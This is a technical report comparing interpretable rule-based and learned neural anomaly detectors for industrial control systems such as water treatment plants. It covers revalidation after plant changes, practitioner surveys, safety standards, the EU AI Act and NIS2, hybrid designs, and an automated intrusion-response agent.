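An interpretable detector offers another safeguard, because an engineer can read what an update changed. If GeCo refitted the tank equation after the meter error, the inflow coefficient would fall from 0.192 to about 0.183, which implies that the tank's floor had grown from 1.45 to 1.52 square metres. Since the floor can't grow, the engineer could conclude that the meter was at fault. The engineer couldn't work this out from the weights of a retrained network.

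### Change records, versions and revalidation

Process data can't show whether a change was authorised, but the plant's own records can. The data look the same whether an engineer or an intruder lowers the level at which the PLC opens MV101, and a detector that adapts automatically would accept the change in both cases. The FBI's 2026 advisory describes intruders who altered PLC logic. If every approved change to equipment, setpoints or code also triggers a review of the detector, an unrecorded change is a reason to investigate.

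Raman and colleagues wrote their lessons for plants on the scale of a city, such as a waterworks that treats 100 million gallons a day. Most of their experiments ran on SWaT, which has about one fourteen-thousandth of that output, so the lessons are untested at full size. They recommend regular online updates and automatic retraining when the data distribution changes, which carry the risk of learning a fault. Two other lessons avoid that risk:

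- As Kim and colleagues also found, a separate network for each of SWaT's six stages did better than one for the whole plant. Small models should also be easier to maintain, since a new pump in the first stage need not mean retraining all six.
- A waiting time before each alarm, and a filter that discards invalid data packets, keep brief glitches from looking like changes in the plant.

The PETRAS guideline recommends that plants periodically reassess a detector against baselines and document every model update. For a set of rules, this record can be short, because comparing the two versions shows that 2.5 became 3, and a reviewer can check the new figure against the pump's data sheet. The edit still needs a test on stored data, because an error that changed the allowance from 0.1 to 1.0 would stop the rule from raising alarms without anyone noticing.

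Retraining a neural network changes nearly every weight, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't show how its detection has changed. The record therefore has to include the training data, preprocessing, settings and threshold so that someone can rebuild the model or go back to the old one. Staff also have to rely more on testing. They can replay normal and attack recordings through both versions, check that the new one still catches the attacks that the old one caught, and run the two side by side for some weeks.

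After the pump replacement, replaying old attacks gives misleading test results for both kinds of detector. Every stored attack still shows the old outflow of 2.5, so the updated detector flags the recording because of the pump, whether or not it can recognise the attack. Its score therefore overstates how well it detects attacks. The plant has to adjust the recordings, simulate the attacks again or stage new ones.

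Getting a change approved can take longer than making it. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that in regulated manufacturing, correcting a model can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and revalidation, partly because the people who see its errors cannot retrain it. The paper's method, designed for visual inspection of products, lets a quality engineer correct the model's stored examples directly. A control engineer can likewise edit a readable rule directly, although in a regulated plant the edited rule may have to wait for the same approval.

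## What do plants use today, and what do standards and regulators ask for?

Learned detectors have caught staged attacks in published tests for years, but few plants run one on their process values. People who work with industrial alarms give reasons for this that have little to do with F1 scores. Standards and laws also limit the choice of detector, though only the rules for shutdown systems come close to requiring logic that an engineer can read.

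### What 18 practitioners said about alarms

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who work on protecting these systems to find out why learned detectors are uncommon in practice. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), divides practitioners' work with alarms into three stages.

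Staff first set up the detection system, for instance by choosing a high limit for the tank level LIT101. When an alarm goes off, operators have to find its cause and coordinate a response. Later, engineers review the stored alarms and improve the rules, perhaps by widening a deadband. Most published detectors help only with raising the alarm, but the participants often struggled with the work that follows, such as diagnosis.

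A neural network that catches more attacks is less useful if operators already have trouble working out what an alarm means, because it gives them more alarms to interpret. Attribution methods don't reliably help, because they often rank the wrong process value first. Fung and colleagues therefore propose AI tools for tasks beyond detection. Reviewing old alarms looks like the easiest place to start, because no incident is under way and an engineer can spend days checking a suggested change to an alarm limit.

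The interviews also revealed barriers to adoption, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists plants' technical capability and regulatory requirements. Limited data collection affects GeCo and mined invariants as much as neural networks, since no algorithm can find a relationship between meters whose readings nobody records. Low trust probably hurts neural networks more, because plant staff who doubt a vendor's claims can at least read a list of rules.

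Fung and colleagues recommend earning staff's trust through interactive pilot projects that show how the model behaves. In a pilot, operators can compare the alarms with events they know about, such as a recent filter cleaning. Like any run on healthy data, a pilot shows the false-alarm rate but not how many attacks the model would miss, so a successful one could make staff more confident than the evidence justifies.

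*Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) asserts that plant operators and maintenance technicians will turn software off the first time it produces a false output they can't explain, but it offers no measurement of this. If it's right, the explanation matters more than the false-alarm rate, because even GeCo raised some false alarms on SWaT. The paper also says that industrial customers are used to systems that behave identically for five to ten years or longer. A detector that needs regular retraining breaks that expectation, while editing a rule once after a pump replacement is much like ordinary maintenance for an engineer.

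### What security teams can see

Many companies leave the search for intruders to a security operations centre, a team that monitors computer systems and responds to incidents. For *A Comparative Study of Security Operations Center Models for Operational Technology*, Gnanasekaran, Nilsen and Heegaard interviewed 14 people about such centres for industrial sites, mostly in Norway. Operational technology (OT) means systems that control physical equipment. Six of the interviewees worked for industrial companies and six for firms that sell monitoring as a service.

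The researchers judged that most organisations still only aspired to monitor the process itself. Many centres have a baseline of normal network traffic, but few combine it with information such as maintenance schedules. Without that information, an analyst can't tell a technician's test from an attack, whichever kind of detector raised the alarm.

Four participants were optimistic that AI could support analysts. One wanted it to find intruders who send a single small probe every five months, which people would overlook. Another hoped it would reduce the work of writing detection rules, as GeCo and the language models that draft invariants are meant to do. A security manager at an industrial company said, "If analysts can't explain what the AI found, that's a problem."

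Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, surveyed 32 ICS security professionals about their sources of evidence. All of them rated network traffic as highly valuable, but only five gave that rating to data from PLCs and other field devices. Three quarters said that such data took a lot of effort to integrate. One reason is that PLC logs record faults for maintenance staff and often leave out what an investigator needs, such as the network address that a command came from. Another is that a plant may need the manufacturer's approval to install a monitoring tool on a PLC.

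These answers reflect the view of security staff. Process engineers usually have a server that stores level and flow measurements, and could already train a detector on them, but security staff may never see that server.

Asiri and colleagues surveyed 20 professionals in a second study. Twelve considered human analysts better than automated systems at spotting anomalies, 18 wanted a person to validate automated alerts before anyone acted on them, and 19 wanted a person involved in detection. The respondents were partly rating their own profession, so the figures are better evidence of what they would accept than of whether people or automated systems detect more anomalies.

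Larger surveys don't establish how common learned detectors are. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), a survey by SANS, a company that sells security training, reports that about one organisation in eight had full visibility of the stages of an attack on its control systems. It also reports that monitoring dropped sharply at the level of controllers and field devices. Process anomaly detectors get their data from that level.

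Organisations detected 49% of incidents within 24 hours, which SANS credits to five years of investment in tools that include anomaly analysis. A single year's figure can't establish that cause, because it doesn't separate companies that bought such tools from those that didn't. Vendors' customer counts are also weak evidence of use, because staff may have switched off the machine-learning part of the product.

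Rules also dominate in software monitoring. Steidl, Dornauer and colleagues (2024), in *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime*, interviewed 15 people at 12 companies about detecting failures in running software. All of them used rules they had defined themselves, and only two companies had built their own AI detectors. Three participants worked on hardware products, including one who led PLC quality assurance at a machinery manufacturer, and all three relied on rules alone. The study is weak evidence about waterworks because software failures differ from physical faults such as clogged pumps, and because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts.

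### What binds the choice

Five documents affect what a plant may install, and they differ in legal force.

| Document | Force | Does it require readable logic? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on functional safety | A standard, binding where contracts or safety regulators call for it | In practice yes, for a shutdown function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety functions | Advice | No, but other evidence has to make up for it |
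| Joint government principles on AI in operational technology | Voluntary | No, but they favour it |
| EU AI Act | Law | No; it requires documentation, testing, oversight and outputs that users can interpret |
| NIS2 directive | Law, through each country's own legislation | No; it requires risk management and incident reporting |

### Why a learned model rarely controls a shutdown

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as the switch that should have stopped the filling at Buncefield. The basic international standard is IEC 61508, and process plants usually follow the version for their sector, IEC 61511. Engineers first decide how much a shutdown function must reduce risk, then assign it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that seldom has to act, level 1 means it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,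 and level 2 on fewer than one in 100.

Much of the standard concerns design mistakes, which spare hardware cannot fix. Engineers write down what the function must do, build the software in steps, and check each step against the one before. A rule such as "If the level passes 1,000 millimetres, close MV101" is easy to handle this way, because a reviewer can find the line of code, compare it with the written requirement, and test it just below and just above the limit.

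A neural network doesn't fit this process because the reviewer has no written requirements to check its individual weights against. This is true even if its weights stay fixed after training, so that the same input always gives the same output. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rates software techniques by safety level, and it marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. An engineer who wants to use a technique with that rating must justify it to the assessor. The AI entry covers software that decides how to respond to a fault, so it doesn't directly address anomaly detectors.

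Testing can't easily replace the review. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than one demand in 100, a plant would need about 300 realistic tests without a failure. Even a detector that caught all 36 of SWaT's attacks would support only a claim of fewer than about 8 failures in 100, which is enough for level 1. GeCo missed five and the expert invariants 17, so by this rough measure neither would reach level 1, even though their readable logic would get them through the review.

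False alarms are the other obstacle. At GeCo's false-alarm rate on SWaT, a detector that automatically closed the inlet valve would stop the plant about once a day, and staff would soon look for a way to bypass it.

ISO and IEC published *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469) in 2024 to give advice where IEC 61508 has little. Under the report, engineers first check whether they can develop and review an AI component using the existing safety standards. If they can't, they check whether additional methods could supply the missing evidence. The existing standards would probably be enough for GeCo's tank equation, because an engineer could copy its four numbers into a PLC and review them like any other code. A large neural network would need the additional methods.

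The technical report also grades AI by its position in the plant. The most demanding case is a component inside the safety system that can make decisions automatically. The least demanding is one that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it can't affect the safety function. An advisory detector that reads copies of the process values and sends messages to a screen comes close to this, as long as nobody starts to depend on it. If operators begin to fill tanks nearer to the limit because the detector has sent no warnings, it affects safety because the shutdown system will have to act more often.

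### What the agencies advise

Nine government agencies in seven countries issued the joint principles of December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. The principles are voluntary and mainly concern machine learning, language models and AI agents, though plants may also apply them to statistical models and other automated logic. Companies that sell industrial monitoring products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to them.

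CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to consider whether an established method already meets the need before they turn to AI. For the SWaT tank, that would mean trying alarm limits and a few invariants first. The agencies list a lack of explainability among the risks because staff who can't follow a system's decisions find it harder to diagnose and correct errors and to audit the system. They recommend that plants explore interpretable models, or tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, where possible. They call it an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial control, which fits the mixed results of attribution methods on SWaT and WADI.

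The agencies' advice on human oversight depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, engineers can put these through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it acts on the plant directly, a problem can grow before operators notice, so the agencies want points at which a person has to step in. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check an AI's output by other means, such as vibration readings, voltages or their own senses.

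To handle drift, the agencies recommend recording a known good state and safe operating bounds, logging the AI's inputs and outputs, validating models in simulation before deployment, and continually updating them with new data. Updating carries the same risk as the adaptive detectors tested on SWaT, because the model can learn to treat a slow fault in the new data as normal. Readable bounds that the updates don't change would limit the damage.

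A plant should set thresholds at which it stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. This fallback is simple when the AI only advises operators, because the ordinary alarms are still there after someone switches it off. It is harder if the plant has loosened those alarms because the AI seemed to make them redundant.

Before buying a detector, plants should compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real events occur, but few vendors' accuracy figures allow this comparison. Contracts should state what AI a product contains and let the operator disable that AI. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the detector has no permanent way in. An intruder who took over such a detector could hide alarms but couldn't use it to reach the PLC.

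### Which detectors the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a neural network is AI under the Act, but the 33 expert invariants for SWaT are not. GeCo is a borderline case. An algorithm chose its equations from data, but the running detector does only simple arithmetic, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some basic statistical methods. The Act therefore separates detectors mostly by whether people or an algorithm produced the model, rather than by whether an engineer can read it.

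The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Annex III doesn't list refineries or food factories, although AI in some regulated machinery can be high-risk under another provision of the Act.

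The preamble adds that components meant only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, and it gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of components that do. A neural network that looks for intruders in a waterworks' network traffic is therefore outside the high-risk group, but one that warns operators of dangerous pressure is probably in it.

A detector trained on SWaT-style process values could be either, because it will catch faults as well as attacks, whatever the plant bought it for. The Act goes by the purpose that the provider states in the instructions and sales material, so a vendor could change the legal position of a neural network by rewriting those documents. A vendor who advertises both uses would find it hard to claim the exclusion, but could still argue that the detector's failure endangers nobody if it only gives advice and an independent system handles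 shutdown.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk detector has to manage risks, document the data and design, keep logs, and test accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These requirements don't include interpretable model weights. A neural network could plausibly comply if its alarms listed the process values likely responsible and the provider accurately reported how often those lists are wrong.

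Providers of critical-infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure. A plant that builds a detector for its own use takes on the provider's duties as well as the user's.

Retraining also has legal consequences. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. A plant that expects to retrain after every pump replacement would benefit from including the retraining procedure in the first assessment.

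Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems listed in Annex III. The date for each plant is set by Article 113, as amended, so buyers should check its current wording before signing a contract.

### What NIS2 asks about detection

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that include energy, drinking water, chemicals and food. EU countries had until October 2024 to turn it into national law, and some were late. Article 21 requires organisations to manage their security risks with measures that are proportionate and take account of the state of the art. One of these measures is incident handling, which the directive defines to include detection. The directive does not prescribe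 a type of detector, though its preamble encourages countries to promote innovative technology, including AI, for detecting attacks.

Some national laws go further. Since May 2023, Germany has required operators of critical facilities to run attack-detection systems that continuously and automatically evaluate data from live operation. Either a rule engine or a neural network can meet that description.

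Reporting deadlines give plants a reason to prefer alarms that people can understand. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and the warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report with the likely cause is due within a month of that notification. A failed invariant gives staff more to report than an anomaly score alone, but they still have to establish whether anyone tampered with the equipment.

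NIS2 may also lead more companies to have their alarms handled by people who don't know the plant. Participants in the study by Gnanasekaran and colleagues expected the directive to push more Norwegian companies towards outsourced monitoring, because few can afford their own monitoring centre. Several warned that outside analysts lack the context to judge industrial alarms and treat them like office IT problems. Interpretable rules can help here, because an outside analyst can read a failed rule over the phone to the operator on shift, who can then check the equipment.

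## When is each kind the better choice, and how can they be combined?

Outside shutdown functions, most plants can legally install either kind of detector. *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approaches in Industrial Monitoring* (De Gasperis and Facchini, 2025) proposes a framework for choosing between them. A company grades each approach as low, medium or high on six properties: interpretability, the data and prior knowledge it needs, flexibility, detection performance, development and upkeep, and cost. It then plots the grades on a radar chart and compares the shapes.

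The chart's grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the chart doesn't show how a plant should weigh one property against another. It also leaves out what happens after an alarm, which is a better place to start when choosing between the two kinds.

### What the alarm triggers

An alarm that stops a plant has to be right far more often than one that sends a technician to look. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are genuine, $L$ the loss that a timely response prevents, and $C$ the cost of responding. On average, a response pays for itself when

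$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose an overflow would cost $1,000,000, an unplanned stop $20,000 and a technician's visit $100. (These figures are invented.) An automatic stop pays if more than one alarm in 50 is genuine, and a visit pays if more than one in 10,000 is. If a plant has one attack a year and its detector raises one false alarm a day, about one alarm in 366 is genuine, which justifies sending a technician but not stopping the plant.

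The same calculation applies to both kinds of detector. A short rule is still the better choice for triggering automatic action, because safety standards make it hard to get a learned model approved for that use. If the detector only gives advice, a plant can consider either kind.

### The process

If an engineer can write down how the process behaves, learning it from data adds work and new errors. Learned models make more sense when nobody can do this. *A Robust Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis scheme based on Recursive Dempster-Shafer Combination Rule* (2022) recommends data-based methods when detailed physical knowledge is missing or when the relationships are too complex or uncertain. But an unknown relationship may still be simple, and then GeCo can find a readable equation for it in the plant's data, so a black box is needed only when the relationship is complicated.

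The choice also depends on how many values interact. *Finding faults* (2021), a review of fault diagnosis, reports that data-driven methods often scale better than models built from physics, and De Gasperis and Facchini argue that only machine learning can fully exploit a factory with thousands of sensors. But a plant with a thousand sensors may consist of 200 tanks and pumps, each with three or four related values, so an engineer can write one rule for each type of equipment and reuse it. A neural network has the advantage when a fault shows only as a slight shift in 20 values at once, because no short rule describes that.

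Whether frequent process changes favor rules or learned models is harder to judge. De Gasperis and Facchini count adaptability as a strength of learned models, but they also write that such models need frequent revalidation and can degrade without warning. The type of change matters more than its frequency. For example, a model trained on all five of a factory's recipes can cope with daily switching among them. If the factory adds a sixth, it has to retrain the model, whereas an engineer can often edit a rule the same day.

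### Data, staff and audits

A plant with years of clean recordings can train either kind of detector. A new plant has no recordings, but it does have design drawings, so rules based on them can run from the first day. De Gasperis and Facchini point to the opposite case, a process so new that no engineer has experience with it, so nobody can write the rules and a model has to learn as data comes in. Until there is enough data, such a plant can rely only on basic limits.

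Someone also has to maintain the detector. Rules require a person who knows the process. A neural network requires a person who knows machine learning, as well as a process expert to judge whether its alarms make sense, and small plants seldom employ both.

Interpretable rules have a clear advantage when an inspector or accident investigator may ask why an alarm did or did not sound, because anyone can recalculate the result by hand from the stored readings. A plant can reproduce a neural network's score by replaying a stored version of the network, but that doesn't explain the score.

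### Three plants

The entries below describe typical sites, and a particular plant may differ.

| | Chemical dosing tank, small water works | Vibration of a large compressor | Power grid with frequent switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm triggers | A stop of the dosing pump | A shutdown at the limit, an inspection below it | An operator's check |
| Physics | Simple and familiar | Partly understood | Familiar |
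| Interacting values | About five | Dozens | Hundreds, but few at each junction |
| Changes | Rare | Load varies daily, overhaul every few years | Several a day |
| Data and staff | Little data, no specialists | Years of data, sometimes a vibration specialist | Much data, few recorded attacks |
| Audits | Likely | Likely for the shutdown | Likely for switching |
| Sensible first choice | Written rules | Fixed limit plus a learned model that advises | Balance equations that use live breaker positions |

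Suppose the works treats 50 cubic metres of water an hour and adds one milligram of chlorine per litre. It then uses 50 grams of chlorine an hour, or half a litre of a solution containing 100 grams per litre. If the dosing tank has a floor area of a quarter of a square metre, its level should fall by 2 millimetres an hour.

An engineer can turn this into a few rules: the pump must not run when no water is flowing, its speed must stay below a fixed cap, and the level must fall at about the expected rate. The last rule is slow because an ordinary level meter needs several hours to show such a small change. The fast protection has to come from a downstream chlorine meter with a high limit that stops the pump. *Detect First, Explain Later* cites the 2021 incident at Oldsmar, Florida, as an intruder's attempt to change chemical dosing from an operator's workstation. A cap that the workstation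 can't alter protects against both intruders and typing errors.

An engineer might still want a learned model if the works draws from a river. River water consumes more chlorine after a storm, and how much more depends on the temperature and on what has washed into the river. A utility with dozens of such works and a central data team could train a model to predict this increase and warn when the dose looks wrong. It would keep the cap and the high limit in place.

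A compressor shaft that turns 6,000 times a minute turns 100 times a second. Imbalance makes it vibrate at 100 hertz, misalignment often at 200, and an unstable oil film at a little under 50. An engineer can write a limit for each frequency, but the normal strength of each vibration varies with load, gas and temperature. A fixed limit therefore has to allow for the roughest normal running, so it can miss an early fault at light load. A learned model can predict the vibration expected at the current load and compare it with the measurement. De Gasperis and Facchini consider it unthinkable to write rules by hand for every combination of signals across a fleet of such machines.

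The argument for machine learning is weaker for one compressor that has run at constant load for ten years. If a specialist reads its vibration spectrum every month, limits on the vibration at a few frequencies may be enough. An overhaul also changes what is normal for the compressor, and collecting new training data from one machine takes a long time.

Suppose two parallel lines in a power grid each carry 100 amperes into a substation. When an operator opens one for maintenance, the other carries 200. A detector trained while both lines were closed may raise an alarm, although nothing is wrong. The rule that the current entering the substation must equal the current leaving it needs no training and holds before and after the switch. To extend such rules across the grid, the detector has to read the breaker positions and use the equations for the present layout.

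An intruder who opens a breaker with a valid command leaves the balance intact, so the detector needs the maintenance schedule as well.

Many local grids don't have meters at every junction, so a rule can't check the balance at the junctions without them. In those grids, a model trained on years of switching data may be the only option. A control room with too many alarms might also prefer the neural network from the Sherlock test, which missed most of the attacks but raised far fewer false alarms than GeCo.

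### Fixed limits and a learned adviser

The compressor already combines both kinds. A fixed limit stops the machine, and a learned model reads copies of the same data and sends advisory alerts to the maintenance team. De Gasperis and Facchini recommend this division for industrial monitoring in general, though they report no measurements of it. Its main advantage is that a bad prediction can't disable the fixed limit. The learned model also doesn't have to detect every anomaly, so the plant can set the model's alarm threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

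Another method builds the physics into the training of the learned model. For a tank, the training can add a penalty whenever the predicted level breaks the balance of flows:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \left(A\,\Delta\hat{h} - (q_{in} - q_{out})\,\Delta t\right)^2$$

Here $A$ is the floor area, $\Delta\hat{h}$ the predicted change in level over the time $\Delta t$, $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ the flows, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty only discourages violations during training, the model can still break the known law on unfamiliar data, although De Gasperis and Facchini write that it respects the law. A separate rule that checks the measured values is safer.

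### Filtering alarms

When a plant runs two detectors, its operators can respond if either one raises an alarm or only if both do. If one detector finds 80% of attacks, the other finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, responding to either finds 94% of attacks, but the operators get the false alarms of both. Requiring both alarms removes most false alarms but finds only 56% of attacks. In practice the misses overlap, because an attack that barely disturbs the process is hard for any detector to find, so the gain from responding to either is smaller.

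The two kinds can be combined by using readable rules to filter a black-box model's alerts. In *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022) tested such a filter on a Siemens factory demonstrator with a PLC, a conveyor belt and a camera. A graph network learned normal network connections and data requests, then flagged unusual ones. A second program learned short, readable descriptions of what the flagged events had in common, such as a connection that uses a remote-login service. The filter showed an alert only if it fitted at least one of the 16 descriptions.

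| Alerts shown | Genuine | False |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 41 |
| Those that fit a description | 64 | 14 |
| Those whose description also matches what influenced the network | 39 | 3 |

The simple filter removed two thirds of the false alerts and no genuine ones. The stricter filter removed 93% of the false alerts but also 39% of the genuine ones, including 14 of the 18 about network scans. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest using the stricter filter to rank alerts instead of hiding them.

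The simple filter probably won't keep its perfect record in a real factory. The genuine alerts all came from 11 scenarios the researchers staged, and the descriptions fit those scenarios closely. A new kind of attack might match none of these descriptions, and the filter would then hide an alarm the network had correctly raised. The tests on the demonstrator also covered network events, not process values.

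Rules can also run first, with a learned model filtering what they flag. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) uses deliberately loose rules to flag almost anything suspicious on office computers, and a learned model then selects which cases people see. The security team sets the model's threshold based on how many cases it can investigate in a day. A waterworks could copy this by flagging every pump start outside the schedule and using a model to pick the five strangest for the operator each day. This setup cannot detect anything the rules miss, because the model only receives the cases they flag.

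*SECUREVENT* (2026) reports the best result for a combination, on synthetic streams of software events. Fixed rules raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the attacks. A learned detector found more but wrongly flagged 1.21% of normal events. Combining the two eliminated false alarms and kept much of the learned detector's advantage. The paper presents this as an illustration of the design, not a benchmark.

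### Expert knowledge in the training data

*Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French nuclear industry, reports the largest gain from adding expert knowledge. It concerns a machine that samples nuclear material in a 13-step cycle. Faults in the sampling step meant the machine produced 6 samples a month instead of 15. Expert rules already monitor the machine. One reports a valve fault if the internal pressure hasn't dropped below 50 hectopascals in the first five minutes of sampling. Such rules detect a fault only after it has happened, and the researchers wanted a warning in advance.

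Researchers trained three algorithms on data from 2021 and 2022, first without expert knowledge and then with it. LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, performed best.

| LightGBM's F1 score | 3 hours ahead | 12 hours ahead | 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Data and expert knowledge | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The scores in these rows come from different tasks. In the data-only version, the algorithm had to predict the 73 sampling faults that the control system logged in a dataset of 4,666 quarter-hours. For the second version, the researchers used the expert rules to redefine the fault, which gave 1,490 faults in 5,994 quarter-hours. A program that always predicted a fault would get an F1 score of about 3% on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

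The new definition also depends on each fault's severity, consequence and priority, and the final dataset still contains those labels. If LightGBM received them as inputs, they may have revealed part of what it had to predict. Its score rose slightly for longer forecasts, which is odd because the other two algorithms did worse at 24 hours than at 3. The test also used stored data from one machine, so the jump from 56% to 93% is weak evidence of how much the expert knowledge helped.

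The benefit to data cleaning is easier to believe. Without expert help, the researchers deleted rows with missing values and statistical outliers, which left 790,000 of 865,715 rows. The experts could tell a maintenance shutdown from a lost sensor signal, and they filled in the lost signals from earlier cycles, which kept about 860,000 rows. They could also tell a sensor glitch from a real early sign of failure, whereas a statistical filter might delete the early sign.

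*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) instead applies expert rules after detection, using data from Purdue University's research reactor. Recurrent networks trained only on normal operation predict eight reactor signals, and large prediction errors raise an alarm. A version of SHAP then scores how much each signal contributed, and written rules classify the pattern of scores as either falsified data or unusual reactor behavior. The method detected replayed data with over 93% accuracy and under 1% false positives. Operators get a readable diagnosis, but its reliability depends on the SHAP scores.

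### Constraints detect, a language model explains

*Detect First, Explain Later* (September 2026) uses readable logic to detect anomalies and a black box only to write the explanations. Engineers write constraints such as "inflow must match the change in tank level". The detector scores how badly the plant breaks each one, keeps the worst score from the last 30 readings and requires the violation to persist. If the score is high enough, a language model, GPT-5-mini, receives a summary of the broken constraints and writes an explanation that cites them by number, so an operator can look up each one.

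Adding the language model left detection practically unchanged. Persistence did matter. With no memory of earlier violations, the detector found no attacks at all.

| Detector | HAI: attacks found | HAI: false alarms | BATADAL: attacks found | BATADAL: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints with memory | 57% | 20 | 60% | 21 |
| Isolation forest | 98% | 328 | 100% | 127 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 723 | 60% | 2 |

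The paper reports 4 false alarms for the constraint detector on HAI, but that is an average over five files, while the other figures are totals. The constraint detector's total is 20, still far below 328 and 723. However, the constraints missed over 40% of the attacks on HAI, far more than GeCo missed in a separate test with its own scoring. On BATADAL, the autoencoder was clearly better because it found as many attacks with a tenth of the false alarms.

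The detector was also slow. On BATADAL, it took an average of 30 hourly readings to raise an alarm, which is more than a day. This may be tolerable for a slow leak but not for a problem with a dosing pump. The paper calls the method training-free. The constraints need no training, but the researchers used recordings of normal operation to set each plant's alarm threshold. They judged the explanations only by reading them and did not test them in a control room.

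### What two systems cost

A plant with two detectors has to update both after a change such as a pump replacement, and different people usually do each update. If a filter connects the detectors, it needs checking too, because the retrained network may raise alarms that the old filter rules don't fit. Filter rules also pile up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exceptions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of security detection rules. In a plant, an exception for a faulty flow meter could outlast the meter and hide a real attack years later.

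The rules and the learned model will sometimes disagree, and a plant can decide in advance how to handle many of these cases. For example, operators could always act when a protective limit is broken, whatever the learned model's output, and inspect during the shift when only the learned model raises an alarm. This policy is simple, but operators may wait hours to investigate an attack that only the learned model can detect.

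Dempster–Shafer theory, named in the title of the 2022 fault-diagnosis paper, combines the evidence numerically. Each detector divides a weight of 1 among "fault", "normal" and "don't know". Suppose the rules give 0.6 to a fault and 0.4 to "don't know", while the learned model gives 0.7 to normal and 0.3 to "don't know". Multiplying the weights in pairs gives 0.18 for a fault, 0.28 for normal, 0.12 for "don't know" and 0.42 for the contradiction between fault and normal. The basic version discards the contradiction and divides the rest by their sum, 0.58, which gives 0.31 for a fault, 0.48 for normal and 0.21 for "don't know".

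The result looks precise, but it doesn't show that the detectors strongly disagree, which is the most useful fact. The calculation also treats them as independent. If both read LIT101 and that meter fails, they may agree on the wrong answer, and the calculation will count one bad reading as two pieces of evidence. A control room would probably do better to show both alarms and the readings behind them.

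### Restarting a live process automatically

In all of these designs, a person decides what happens after the alarm, unless a fixed limit triggers a response first. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained software to make that decision. They tested it at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm on a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. In the test, an intruder tries to break into a supervisory computer and use it to tamper with the tanks.

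Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts of the traffic between the parts of the network and to each computer and PLC. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, changes its credentials and gives it a new network address, but can also interrupt the process.

The researchers set a penalty of 10 for each step a tank is tampered with, 3 for resetting a tank process and 2 for resetting a computer. The agent learned by trial and error in a simulation to keep the total penalty low. Its best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got, updates them from the packet counts and passes the resulting probabilities to a neural network, which chooses the action. In the replica, its penalties were close to those of an agent that could see everything the intruder did.

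Le and Stadler also tested a simpler readable strategy, which multiplies the probability of each bad state by its cost and resets when the result exceeds the cost of a reset. If tampering with a tank costs 10 and a restart costs 3, the strategy restarts the tank once the probability of tampering passes 30%. An engineer can see that, near that threshold, about seven in ten restarts would interrupt a healthy process. The neural network did better in simulation against all three types of intruder, but it has no explicit threshold that an engineer could question in this way.

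The costs matter more than the choice of algorithm. A restart cost of 3 may be reasonable for a water tank, but restarting a reactor could ruin a batch or create a new hazard. The agent also doesn't read levels or temperatures, so it can't tell whether the process is safe to interrupt. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and have studied only one configuration.

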